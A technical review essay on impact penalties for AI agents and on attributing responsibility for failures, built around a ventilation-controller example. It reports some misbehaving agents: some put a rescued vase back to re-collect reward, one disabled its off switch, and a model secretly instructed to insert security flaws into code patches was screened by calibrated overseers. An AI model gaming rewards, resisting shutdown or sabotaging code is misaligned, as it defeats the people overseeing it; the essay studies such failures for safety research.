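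### Two ways to measure change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

$$
r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})
$$

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty should stop an agent from walking into a vase to save a few steps, but not from breaking eggs for an omelette, where the reward is large.

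Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

$$
d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr)
$$

|S| is the number of possible states. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, shrinks by a fixed factor for every step it would need to get there, and is 0 if it can't get there at all. Suppose the neighbouring room has only two states, warm and cold. The agent can cool it in one hour but needs three hours to warm it, and the factor is 0.9. If the agent leaves the room cold when it would otherwise have been warm, the reachability of "warm" falls from 1 to 0.9³, or 0.73. The reachability of "cold" rises, which doesn't count. The penalty is half of 0.27, or about 0.14. If nobody could ever warm the room again, it would be 0.5.

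Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write it as

$$
R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|
$$

R is the task reward, ∅ is the do-nothing action, and n is the number of other goals. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The goals can be random. The idea is that spilling paint or breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the ones the designers forgot to mention. The 2019 version also divides the penalty by the total value of doing nothing, so that it doesn't depend on the scale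 of the rewards.

In the vent example, suppose that doing nothing means leaving the vent shut, and that the only other goal is for the neighbouring room to stay warm for the current hour. At high carbon dioxide, Q is 0.7 for opening the vent in both buildings. In the draughty building, Q is 1 for doing nothing, so the penalty is 0.3λ. In the warm-air building, Q is 0 for doing nothing, so the penalty is 0.7λ, even though opening the vent helps the neighbours. Attainable utility preservation penalises improvements as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects its operators to switch it off could otherwise disable the switch without penalty, since staying on makes it better able to pursue its goals.

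### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works badly if the world changes by itself. In one of the 2018 test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The sushi was there at the start, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take it off the belt before the person can eat it.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break, the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every step after the rescue. In the experiments, some agents collected the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt.

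The stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) also uses this baseline, and its agent estimates the values of states in imagined situations.

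Each baseline requires different knowledge about doing nothing:

| Baseline | What the agent must know about doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Nothing |
| Inaction | The result of doing nothing at every step since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | The result of doing nothing once, in every situation the agent meets |
| Stepwise inaction with delayed effects | The result of doing nothing many times in a row, starting from two different states |

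The last row matters if opening a vent at two o'clock chills the room at three. By three, the room would turn cold even if the agent then did nothing, so the stepwise baseline includes the cold and the agent isn't penalised for it. The usual remedy is to make two predictions at two o'clock, one with the vent just opened and one with it left shut, both assuming that the agent does nothing from then on.

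This remedy can still miss effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to leave for the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the baseline of doing nothing already includes a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to turn back. The paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction from the start. To use that baseline, a controller that has always opened its vent in stuffy air would need to know what a whole day without ventilation would be like.

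The starting state is the only baseline that an ordinary log always contains. But an agent that uses this baseline still needs to know about actions it hasn't tried, because both distance measures depend on what the agent could do next. If the controller has never turned up the heating next door, its log doesn't show how long it would take to warm that room again.

### A penalty of zero for the usual action

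Suppose the agent learns Q from its own log. As in the proof with the two buildings, the log is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for doing nothing at high carbon dioxide, so the true penalty could be anything from 0 to 0.7. The agent's estimate then depends on how it chooses a value for doing nothing there. The table shows three ways to choose it when the room is warm at the start of the hour.

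| How the agent fills the gap | Q for doing nothing | Penalty for opening the vent | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts the same outcome as for its usual action | 0.7 | 0 | The vent has no effect |
| It assumes that the room stays as it is | 1 | 0.3 | The building is draughty |
| It leaves the value at an initial zero | 0 | 0.7 | It is a warm-air building |

If opening the vent earns 0.5 more task reward than leaving it shut, and λ is 2, the agent should open the vent only if the penalty is below 0.25. In the draughty building, the correct penalty of 0.3 would keep the vent shut. But some world models trained on narrow behaviour partly ignored the action, and a model that ignores it completely predicts the same outcome whether the vent is open or shut. The two Q values are then equal, so the penalty is zero and the agent opens the vent every time. The penalty disappears in exactly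 the situations where the agent always does the same thing, so it can't discourage a harmful habit. Raising λ doesn't help, because the penalty it multiplies is zero.

The same log can also lead the agent to overestimate the penalty. If the vent has no effect but the agent assumes that the room would have stayed warm without it, the estimated penalty is 0.3. The agent then leaves the vent shut and lets the air go stale to prevent cold hours that the vent doesn't cause. Extrapolating from nearby actions can also make the penalty too large. For the vent that always opens by at least 60 percent, the earlier straight-line estimate of 30 percentage points would stop the agent from opening it fully, whereas the curve's estimate of 12 points would allow it.

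An agent that keeps learning may recover from an excessive penalty on its usual action, because it switches to doing nothing and can correct its estimate from what happens. With a penalty of zero, it keeps its habit and collects no new evidence. For an action the agent has never tried, an excessive penalty is instead the error that lasts, as with the greedy learners described earlier.

The zero-penalty failure is an inference from the formulas and from how models that ignore actions behave. For many learning methods, it is only one possible result. But for one method that separates an agent's effects from everything else, its design would make it fail this way if it were trained on a narrow log.

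Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, train a network to split each observed change e into a normal part, ê_n, and a part due to the action, ê_c. The network predicts the normal part without seeing the action. Training minimises the average of

$$
(\hat e_c+\hat e_n-e)^2+w\,(\hat e_n-e)^2
$$

The second term, with weight w, makes the normal part explain as much of the change as it can. If the agent always takes the same action in a given situation, the situation alone predicts the change as well as the situation and the action together. A flexible enough network then minimises both terms by treating the average change as normal and setting the action's part to zero. It would classify cold rooms as normal when carbon dioxide is high. Corcoll and colleagues avoided this in their main tests by training on 500,000 samples from a random policy. They list the need for varied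 actions as a limitation and note that it applies to any model that predicts the results of actions.

### How the experiments estimated the comparison

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and left learning this from experience to future work. Their agents did learn from experience which states could be reached from which others. They started with a table that assumed no state could be reached from any other, and updated it after each move they observed.

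This starting assumption can make the penalty too small or too large. If the agent has never been in the baseline state, that state looks like a dead end, so the agent seems to have lost almost nothing by leaving it. In a building described by ten switches, which has 1,024 states, the penalty would be at most 1/1,024, however much damage the agent had done. If the baseline state is familiar and the current one is new, the current state looks like the dead end, and the agent seems to have lost nearly everything. These errors were unlikely to matter in the experiments, because the agents explored small grid worlds, acting completely at random at first and gradually less so over 9,000 episodes.

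The 2019 experiments with attainable utility preservation also used small grid worlds, with five actions including doing nothing. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its learned policy for another 2,000, with some random actions. It passed four of five tests, including one that required it not to push a crate into a corner. It failed the fifth by disabling its off switch, because it compared only one step with doing nothing, and the shutdown came later. A version that passed all five used the learned Q values and a perfect model that looked nine steps ahead. Turner and colleagues prove that the estimated penalty converges to the correct one, but the proof assumes the agent never stops exploring.

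The 2020 experiments used a much larger and more chaotic game called SafeLife, in which an agent can destroy fragile patterns of green cells. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network used its observations to construct an arbitrary goal. A separate policy then pursued this goal for a million steps to learn the goal's Q values. The researchers froze these values and trained the agent on its real task with the penalty.

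| Task | Side effects with the penalty, relative to the same algorithm without it |
|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% |

The policy that supplied the Q values pursued a different goal from the final agent, and in some situations it may rarely have chosen to do nothing. The penalty still reduced side effects on all four tasks, so the estimates don't have to be perfect. But Turner and colleagues found that goals based on more complex descriptions of the game were harder to learn and usually led to more side effects. They suspect badly learned Q values were the reason.

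Of these experiments, the one in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* comes closest to testing the zero-penalty failure. The agent had to learn from its own experience what happens when it does nothing. Where it hadn't yet tried this, it assumed that the state would stay the same. The results were similar to those with an exact model. But the agents again started with completely random behaviour, so they would have done nothing in about a fifth of their early steps.

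The default assumption was also correct in nearly all the test environments, because boxes and vases stay where they are if the agent does nothing. Only the sushi moves by itself, on a belt. In that environment, an agent with a learned approximation of the values interfered with the sushi in 5 percent of episodes with the do-nothing baseline and 64 percent without it. This shows that the baseline helps when the agent has learned what doing nothing leads to. To test the failure, an experimenter would have to stop the agent from ever doing nothing while the belt is moving, then compare its estimated penalties with the simulator's.

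### Avoiding unfamiliar actions

One reply is that an agent doesn't need a correct penalty for every action, because it could avoid actions with little data, as the pessimistic algorithms described earlier do. This works if the dangerous actions are the unfamiliar ones. For example, a robot with a million recorded steps of standing still and walking around furniture, and none of climbing on it, can do its job without learning what climbing would break.

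A rule against unfamiliar actions fails if the agent's habitual actions cause the harm. Under this rule, the vent controller keeps opening the vent in stuffy air, so the draughty building has as many cold hours as before.

The agent could instead assume the worst about its habit and apply the largest penalty that fits the log, which is 0.7. It would then leave the vent shut, an action it has not tested. In the warm-air building, this would raise the share of cold hours from 30 to 100 percent. The agent would receive no penalty, because the penalty measures the difference from doing nothing, and leaving the vent shut counts as doing nothing.

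In real systems, doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the crash is the baseline for comparison, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. Corcoll and colleagues describe an agent that is next to a bomb and loses health if it stays there, although it could have moved away. Their method therefore compares an action with the average over all possible actions. This can attribute the lost health to the decision to stay, but it requires data on every action instead of two.

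Some systems have no obvious do-nothing action. If the vent stays in its last position until it receives a command, doing nothing after an hour with the vent open means leaving it open. The stepwise penalty for keeping it open is correctly zero, but the owner can't learn from that what would happen if the vent were shut.

Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline represents what happens by default and needn't be safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that these methods use the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well an agent performs. But a strong penalty makes the agent fall back on the baseline. In SafeLife, when the researchers raised the penalty weight λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. That was safe because the fragile patterns in the game survive if nobody touches them.

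### Penalties that adjust to observed harm

Choosing λ is difficult, because a small value permits harm and a large one paralyses the agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it automatically. Several overseers, which can be Q functions or smaller language models, give each possible action a score. The penalty Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between an action's scores and those of a baseline action. The agent takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates

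$$
\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)
$$

Here α is the average loss that the designers are willing to accept, and η is the step size. Each harmful outcome makes the agent more cautious, and each harmless one makes it slightly bolder. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after t + 1 steps is at most

$$
\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}
$$

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. But it assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, and that every other action has a penalty above zero.

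Suppose the vent controller uses this method in the draughty building, with a loss of 1 for every cold hour. Let α and η both be 0.1, and let U be 0.5 higher for opening the vent. If Δ has its correct value of 0.3, the agent opens the vent when the weight λ is below 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. The weight settles around this value, and the agent opens the vent in about a third of the hours with high carbon dioxide. The room is then cold in 10 percent of those hours, as intended.

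Δ is zero if it comes from a model that ignores the action. The agent opens the vent every hour, 30 percent of the hours are cold, and λ rises by 0.02 per hour on average. After 1,000 hours λ is about 20, but the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The owner could at least notice that λ keeps growing while the losses don't fall, which suggests that the penalty misses whatever causes the losses.

The other assumption fails in the warm-air building. Even with the correct Δ of 0.7, the early cold hours raise λ until the agent shuts the vent, usually within a few days. From then on every hour is cold, which raises λ further, so the agent never opens the vent again. The method raises λ in response to losses whether or not the agent caused them. It relies on the designers knowing that doing nothing is harmless, which they can't learn from calibration.

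Overman and Bayati's main experiments satisfy these conditions much better than the vent does. A language model wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, using a different amount of effort for each patch. Half the time, the model had a secret instruction to insert a security flaw into the most thorough patch. It never had such an instruction for the least thorough patch, which served as the baseline.

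| Method | Patches chosen with an inserted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The calibration worked well here, although much of the gain in solved problems was lost. But the overseers could read all three patches before the agent chose one, and the researchers ran the project's tests on each, so they could inspect the baseline every time. A controller deciding whether to open the vent can't inspect in the same way what the next hour would be like with it shut.

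A second experiment used text adventures, which have no do-nothing option, so the baseline was the choice with the fewest ethical violations according to a language model. The loss counted only violations beyond the baseline's, which gave the baseline zero loss by definition. In one game, with a target of 10 percent, the violation rate was 10.9 percent, compared with 21.5 percent without the penalty.

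They also compared their method with attainable utility preservation in a grid world where the number of animals changes with the seasons. When both methods did harm in about 22.5 percent of steps, the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-λ agent earned 62. Adjusting λ is useful when the risk changes over time, but both agents used Q values calculated from a known model of the environment, so neither had to learn them from a log. Staying put, the baseline action, also counts as harm if an animal is in the agent's cell. This may help explain why the fixed-λ agent waited longer in summer and still did more harm.

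Calibration can produce some of the missing data as a by-product. In the draughty building, the agent with the correct Δ shuts the vent in about two thirds of the hours with high carbon dioxide, so its log contains both actions. But it tends to shut the vent just after cold hours, because those raise λ. If cold weather lasts for several hours and the log doesn't include the weather, a simple comparison of the two actions would make shutting the vent look worse than it is. Controlling for λ doesn't solve this, because the agent always does the same thing for a given situation and λ.

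## What responsibility estimates need to know

A side-effect penalty compares an action with a baseline before the outcome is known. After something has gone wrong, people usually ask about one event. The room next door turned cold at three o'clock last Tuesday while the vent was open, and the neighbours want to know whether the vent caused it. Even if the owner knew that opening the vent raises the share of cold hours by 20 percentage points, that wouldn't answer their question, because some cold hours would have been cold anyway, and Tuesday's may be one of them.

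### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, which they first published in 2000, study a measure made for this question. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the action, given that both did happen. With x for an open vent, x′ for a shut one, y for a cold room and y′ for a room that isn't cold, it is

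$$
PN=P\bigl(Y(x')=y'\mid x,\,y\bigr)
$$

Suppose a trial finds that 10 percent of hours with high carbon dioxide are cold when the vent is shut. In the log, the vent was open for 1,000 such hours, and 300 of them were cold. With the vent shut, about 100 of the 1,000 would have been cold, but neither the log nor the trial shows which 100. If they are all among the 300, opening the vent was necessary for the other 200 to be cold, and PN is two thirds. If none of them are, opening the vent caused all 300 cold hours and prevented another 100, and PN is 1.

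The general bounds of Tian and Pearl are

$$
\max\left\{0,\ \frac{P(y)-P(Y(x')=y)}{P(x,y)}\right\}\le PN\le \min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(Y(x')=y')-P(x',y')}{P(x,y)}\right\}
$$

The controller never shuts the vent in these hours, so P(x′, y′) is zero. The lower bound is 0.2/0.3, and the upper bound is 0.9/0.3, which the formula caps at 1. Nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. Without the trial, the share of hours that would be cold with the vent shut is unknown, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1.

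| Cold hours with the vent shut, according to the trial | PN for a given cold hour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.67 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.33 to 1 |
| 30% to 70% | 0 to 1 |
| 85% | 0 to 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 |

In the first row, the draughty building, and the last, the warm-air building, the average effect is enough to determine whether the vent caused each cold hour. Over a wide range in the middle, even an exact trial doesn't help determine whether the vent caused a particular cold hour. At 30 percent, the vent has no effect on average, but it could still have caused all 300 cold hours if it prevented 300 others.

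We can get a single number by assuming that opening the vent never prevents a cold hour. PN then equals the lower bound, which is two thirds if the trial gives 10 percent. A trial result above 30 percent would refute this assumption, but a lower one can't confirm it. Epidemiologists often write this number as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, here 30/10 or 3. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible, because PN is then above one half, or "more probable than not". If the action sometimes prevents the outcome, PN may be higher still, so the rule is cautious as long as there is no confounding.

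Measured background conditions can also narrow the bounds, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half of the 1,000 hours were windy. Of the 500 windy hours, 250 were cold with the vent open and none would have been cold with it shut. Of the 500 calm hours, 50 were cold with it open and 100 would have been cold with it shut. The totals are still 300 and 100, but the open vent was necessary for the cold in all 250 cold windy hours, so PN over all cold hours is at least 83 percent. If Tuesday was windy, its PN is 100 percent. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly tightens the bounds by using whatever parts of the causal structure the analyst knows.

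Confounding biases estimates of an average effect, but it can help estimate responsibility once a trial has supplied the average. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit about a man who took a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people with the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 without it, so the manufacturer argues that the drug does little harm. The trial's relative risk would give a PN of only 12.5 percent. But among people who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The trial implies that 1.4 percent of all people would die without the drug, and the 28 non-users who died already make up 1.4 percent of the 2,000 people who chose. So no user would have died without the drug, which means that PN is 1 and the drug killed the man. People's choices were informative because those who were going to die anyway had avoided the drug. The vent controller's choices don't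 provide this kind of information, because they depend only on carbon dioxide.

### Why a perfect trial still leaves a gap

The range from two thirds to 1 would stay the same however long the owner ran the trial. The vent is either open or shut in each hour, so the owner learns how often the room is cold under each action, but not how the two potential outcomes pair up within an hour. Statisticians call this pairing the coupling.

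*Counterfactual World Models* gives a simple example. Let U be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the outcome under action a be Y(a) = U. In one world, the outcome under another action is Y(a′) = U. In a second world, it is Y(a′) = 1 − U. Both actions produce uniformly distributed outcomes in both worlds, so no experiment can distinguish the two, even with perfect overlap, no confounding and an infinite sample. But if action a has just produced 0.9, then a′ would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. Whatever outcome a produced, the estimate for a′ that minimises the largest possible error is 0.5.

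*Counterfactual World Models* proves that training a generative model does not determine its counterfactuals. Such a model turns random numbers into outcomes, so we could work out which random number U fits what happened and reuse it with a different action. But if we swap U for 1 − U inside the model for action a′ only, the model predicts exactly the same distribution of outcomes for every action and gives different counterfactuals. A better fit to the data can't show which version is right.

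The same gap affects questions about harm. *WhatIf* proves that ordinary data determine the average effect of switching actions but not the probability that switching makes things worse in a given case. For example, keeping the vent shut would avoid a net 200 cold hours in 1,000, but it could turn anywhere from 0 to 100 hours cold that would have been fine with the vent open.

An agent trained only to improve its average reward can ignore this problem. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train agents by comparing what happened with what other actions would have led to under the same random events, which separates the effect of an action from luck. Several causal models usually fit the same environment, and any of them gives correct learning updates on average. But the choice of model matters to someone investigating what happened last Tuesday, because two models that fit equally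 well can give different answers about whether the vent caused the cold.

### Correcting a prediction with the observed outcome

For many physical systems, a modest assumption about the forces involved fills the gap. Suppose a world model predicts that a boat will end up 10 metres to port under one heading and 4 metres to port under another. The boat takes the first heading and ends up 7 metres to port, so a hidden current must have pushed it 3 metres to starboard. If the current would have pushed it equally far under the other heading, it would have ended up 1 metre to port. *Counterfactual World Models* applies this rule to any observed outcome y:

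$$
\hat y(a')=y+\mu(a')-\mu(a)
$$

Here μ is the world model's average prediction for an action in that situation. The rule requires no new training and no pairs of outcomes from the same event. It is exact if the hidden disturbance adds the same amount under every action.

More generally, the paper assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Each can change the other's effect only by first moving the system, so over a short time they hardly influence each other. As the duration gets shorter, the share of the disturbance's variance that the rule fails to explain shrinks with the square of the duration, so halving the duration cuts that share to about a quarter. No method using the same kind of data can improve on this rate in general.

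The rule still needs overlap, because it uses the average prediction for the action the agent did not take. The paper's experiments provide overlap by drawing actions at random.

In those experiments, the model received camera images from simulators of a robot hand, a robot arm, a ball-in-cup toy and a container of liquid. The researchers replayed each event with different actions but the same disturbance to get the true answers. The uncorrected models explained 38 to 46 percent of the variance in these answers (R-squared), and the corrected ones explained 86 to 96 percent. A predictor with perfect knowledge of the simulator, but no information about how the event had turned out, reached only about 50 percent. On a fifth simulator, an underwater vehicle, the corrected models required sixteen times as much data to reach 90 to 94 percent.

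The rule fails if the disturbance changes how strongly the action works. When the simulated hand had a faulty motor that delivered a varying fraction of each command, correcting the model's internal features lowered R-squared from about 41 percent to between 6 and 11 percent. The rule also fails around contacts, because the disturbance can affect whether a pusher touches a block at all. In that case it did worse than ignoring the outcome, even with perfect average predictions. It doesn't work on raw pixels either, because adding and subtracting images leaves a ghost of the boat instead of moving it. Ordinary data can reveal some of these problems, for example if outcomes vary much more under one action than another, but it can't confirm that the disturbance leaves the action's effect unchanged.

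For the vent, the owner should apply the rule to the temperature, not to the label "cold". If cold is coded as 1, the rule gives 1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, which would suggest a PN of 20 percent, although we know it is at least 67 percent. Suppose a room counts as cold below 16 degrees, and the model predicts 16.5 degrees with the vent open and 18 with it shut. On Tuesday the room fell to 15.5 degrees with the vent open, so the rule estimates that it would have been 15.5 + 18 − 16.5 = 17 degrees with the vent shut. That is above 16, so by this estimate the vent made the difference. This estimate is reasonable if Tuesday's hidden disturbance was a weak radiator next door. If it was wind blowing in through the vent, shutting the vent would also have kept out the wind, and the room might have been warmer than 17 degrees.

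### Comparing an action with what is normal

Corcoll and colleagues instead base their Controlled Effect Network on the observation that people assign causes by comparing events with what is normal. If lightning starts a forest fire, people name the lightning as the cause and not the oxygen, because a forest always has oxygen. Asking only whether some other action would have changed the outcome attributes too many effects to the agent. An agent standing next to a box would count as controlling it even while doing nothing, because it could have pushed the box.

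Their formula defines the blame for a change e as the difference between that change and the average change over all possible actions:

$$
\text{blame}(a)=e(a)-E_{\tilde a}\bigl[e(\tilde a)\bigr]
$$

Suppose opening the vent cools the neighbouring room by 2 degrees and keeping it shut leaves the temperature unchanged. The average change is −1 degree, so the formula assigns 1 degree of cooling to opening the vent and 1 degree of warming to keeping it shut. If the controller could also run a heater that warms the room by 5 degrees, the average would be +1 degree. The formula would then assign 3 degrees of cooling to opening the vent and 1 degree of cooling to keeping it shut. The estimates therefore depend on which actions are available, even if the controller never runs the heater.

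The network learns this split from images. One test hides everything the network labels as outside the agent's control, then checks which changes in a game a classifier can still recognise. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The comparison method learns by predicting which action the agent took.

| Game | Object | Controlled Effect Network | Action guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | Agent | 1.00 | 0.47 |
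| Spiders | Spider, not controlled (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Clusters | Boxes that the agent pushes | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Lights | Lights that a distant button controls | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Agent | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Skull, not controlled (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The comparison method classified the action correctly about 88 percent of the time but picked out the wrong parts of the image, so a method can recognise an action without identifying its effects.

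These scores come from networks trained on random actions, which give the method the varied data it needs. In another test, the network learned from an agent's own data and helped that agent explore, but the agent was still learning and so still varied its actions.

An estimate can also miss the effect of a habit if the habit itself counts as normal. Corcoll and colleagues mention that applying the formula to reward, with the agent's own policy as the norm, gives the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. If a controller always opens its vent, opening the vent is the norm, so that action's advantage is zero however cold the room gets.

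The network's estimates are also averages. It predicts from the image before the action, so it produces the same estimate for every hour that looks the same at the start. That estimate doesn't show whether Tuesday's cold came from the vent or from an unusual gust.

### Several causes and several agents

Suppose the vent and a window were both open on Tuesday, and either one alone would have chilled the room. Shutting only one of them would have made no difference, so each fails the test of necessity, although the two together clearly chilled the room.

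Joseph Halpern and his co-authors developed definitions of causation that handle such cases. They describe an event with structural equations, which state how each variable would respond to changes in the others. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines the degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. If we shut the window, the cold depends on the vent, so k is 1 and the vent's degree of responsibility is one half. In an 11–0 vote, five people would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is one sixth. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a degree of 1.

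To calculate this for Tuesday, the owner has to know what would have happened with only the vent open, with only the window open, and with both shut. If one program always opens both at high carbon dioxide, its log contains none of these three cases. A trial that varies only the vent adds one of them. Each case also raises the coupling problem, because the definition is about a single afternoon.

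When agents respond to one another, the analyst needs to know what each agent would have done in situations that never arose, as well as how the environment would have responded. If the vent had stayed shut at two o'clock, for example, the heating controller next door might have acted differently at half past. If the agents are programs, we can often tell from their code what they would have done, but not how the environment would have responded. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) extend the structural approach to several agents that act over many steps and see only part of the situation. Their definition of a cause takes account of how the agents' actions depend on one another. Their measures of responsibility depend on how many of the causes an agent takes part in and how far it could have changed its own share.

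*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses another way to share responsibility, the Shapley value from game theory, to find which steps made a language-model agent fail. In one simulated test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the agent repeats it. Starting from a failed run, repeating either step alone lowers the chance of failure by 70 points, from 100 to 30 percent. Repeating both lowers it to 9 percent, a drop of 91 points, which is less than the 140 we get by adding the two separate drops. The Shapley value averages each step's contribution over the possible orders of repeating them. A step contributes 70 points if we repeat it first and 21 if we repeat it second, or 45.5 on average. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third.

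Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, both steps would have a degree of responsibility of 1, because fixing either one could have prevented the failure. This definition measures how close the outcome came to depending on each step, whereas the Shapley value divides up a total and gives each step one half. Both results follow from the same causal facts, so no experiment can decide between them.

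### Replaying the failed runs of language-model agents

Language-model agents often work in software that a developer can reset, so an investigator, unlike the owner of the vent, can go back to the moment before a decision. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) set the basic task of finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. It defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition is counterfactual, but the benchmark's answers come from people who read the logs. According to Shah, the best language models matched their choice of step only about 14 percent of the time.

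Some of the labels are doubtful. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and found the correct answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones. High scores on other benchmarks can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that always naming the last step gives the right answer 88 percent of the time on one set of runs and 96 percent on another. In a data set that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines, the last step with any written reasoning is the faulty one 99.7 percent of the time, because of how the researchers inserted the errors.

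Ma and colleagues therefore tested explanations of which step went wrong by editing an instruction or plan at that step and running the agents again from there. This turned 18 to 28 percent of failed attempts into successes on two sets of tasks, and confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 percent of the explanations. They also found that several edits could each repair the same run, so there is often no single responsible step. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) similarly scores steps by changing them and searches for the smallest edit that makes the run succeed. *AgenTracer* (2025) trains a model to locate faults, using corrections of failed runs and deliberate errors in successful ones.

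A repaired run can also be luck, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this. The researchers collected 62 runs in which small models repeatedly failed at office tasks for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds for late deliveries. Thirteen stronger models each read the failed runs and proposed a replacement action for one step in each. The researchers restored the exact state before that step, took the new action and let the original agent continue, five times. They did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted its success rate from that of the replacement.

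The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. The differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably, and 5 of the failures could not be repaired by any model. When the researchers chose a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there, the agent succeeded 28 percent of the time. Without this comparison, they would have credited that success to the diagnosis. Naming the last step was no longer a good shortcut, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45 points when it could choose the step and 28 when it had to choose the last one.

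In one failed run, the agent's final email to a customer was missing or incomplete. When nine models each replaced the email at step 43, the agent succeeded in at least four out of five attempts, compared with one out of five when it repeated its own email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three out of five attempts, compared with none when it repeated its own action. Both changes helped, so neither result shows that its step was the only cause. Canale and Soulis note that their score rewards an effective repair, which may not be at the step where the run first went wrong.

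### What a replay measures

These replays hold the situation fixed but not the chance events that follow, so they estimate an action's average outcome in one exact state. That is much more specific than an average over all runs, but it still isn't the action's effect in a single run. Shah points out that replays can also mislead. If we repeat an early, irrelevant step, the agent also makes all its later decisions again, including the one that mattered, so the early step seems to have an effect. Shah's remedy is to look for the last step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. For example, an agent might read a message with a hidden instruction, decide to pay a refund and then pay it. Once it has decided, repeating the payment step doesn't change the outcome, so the method picks out the decision. Shah has validated the method only on simulated cases with known answers.

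To replay the single event, we would have to repeat the chance events too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They then ran five copies of each state, using a fixed program instead of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time, because the saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position as well made every copy match the original. The final grade was the same in all cases, so checking only the grade would have missed the error.

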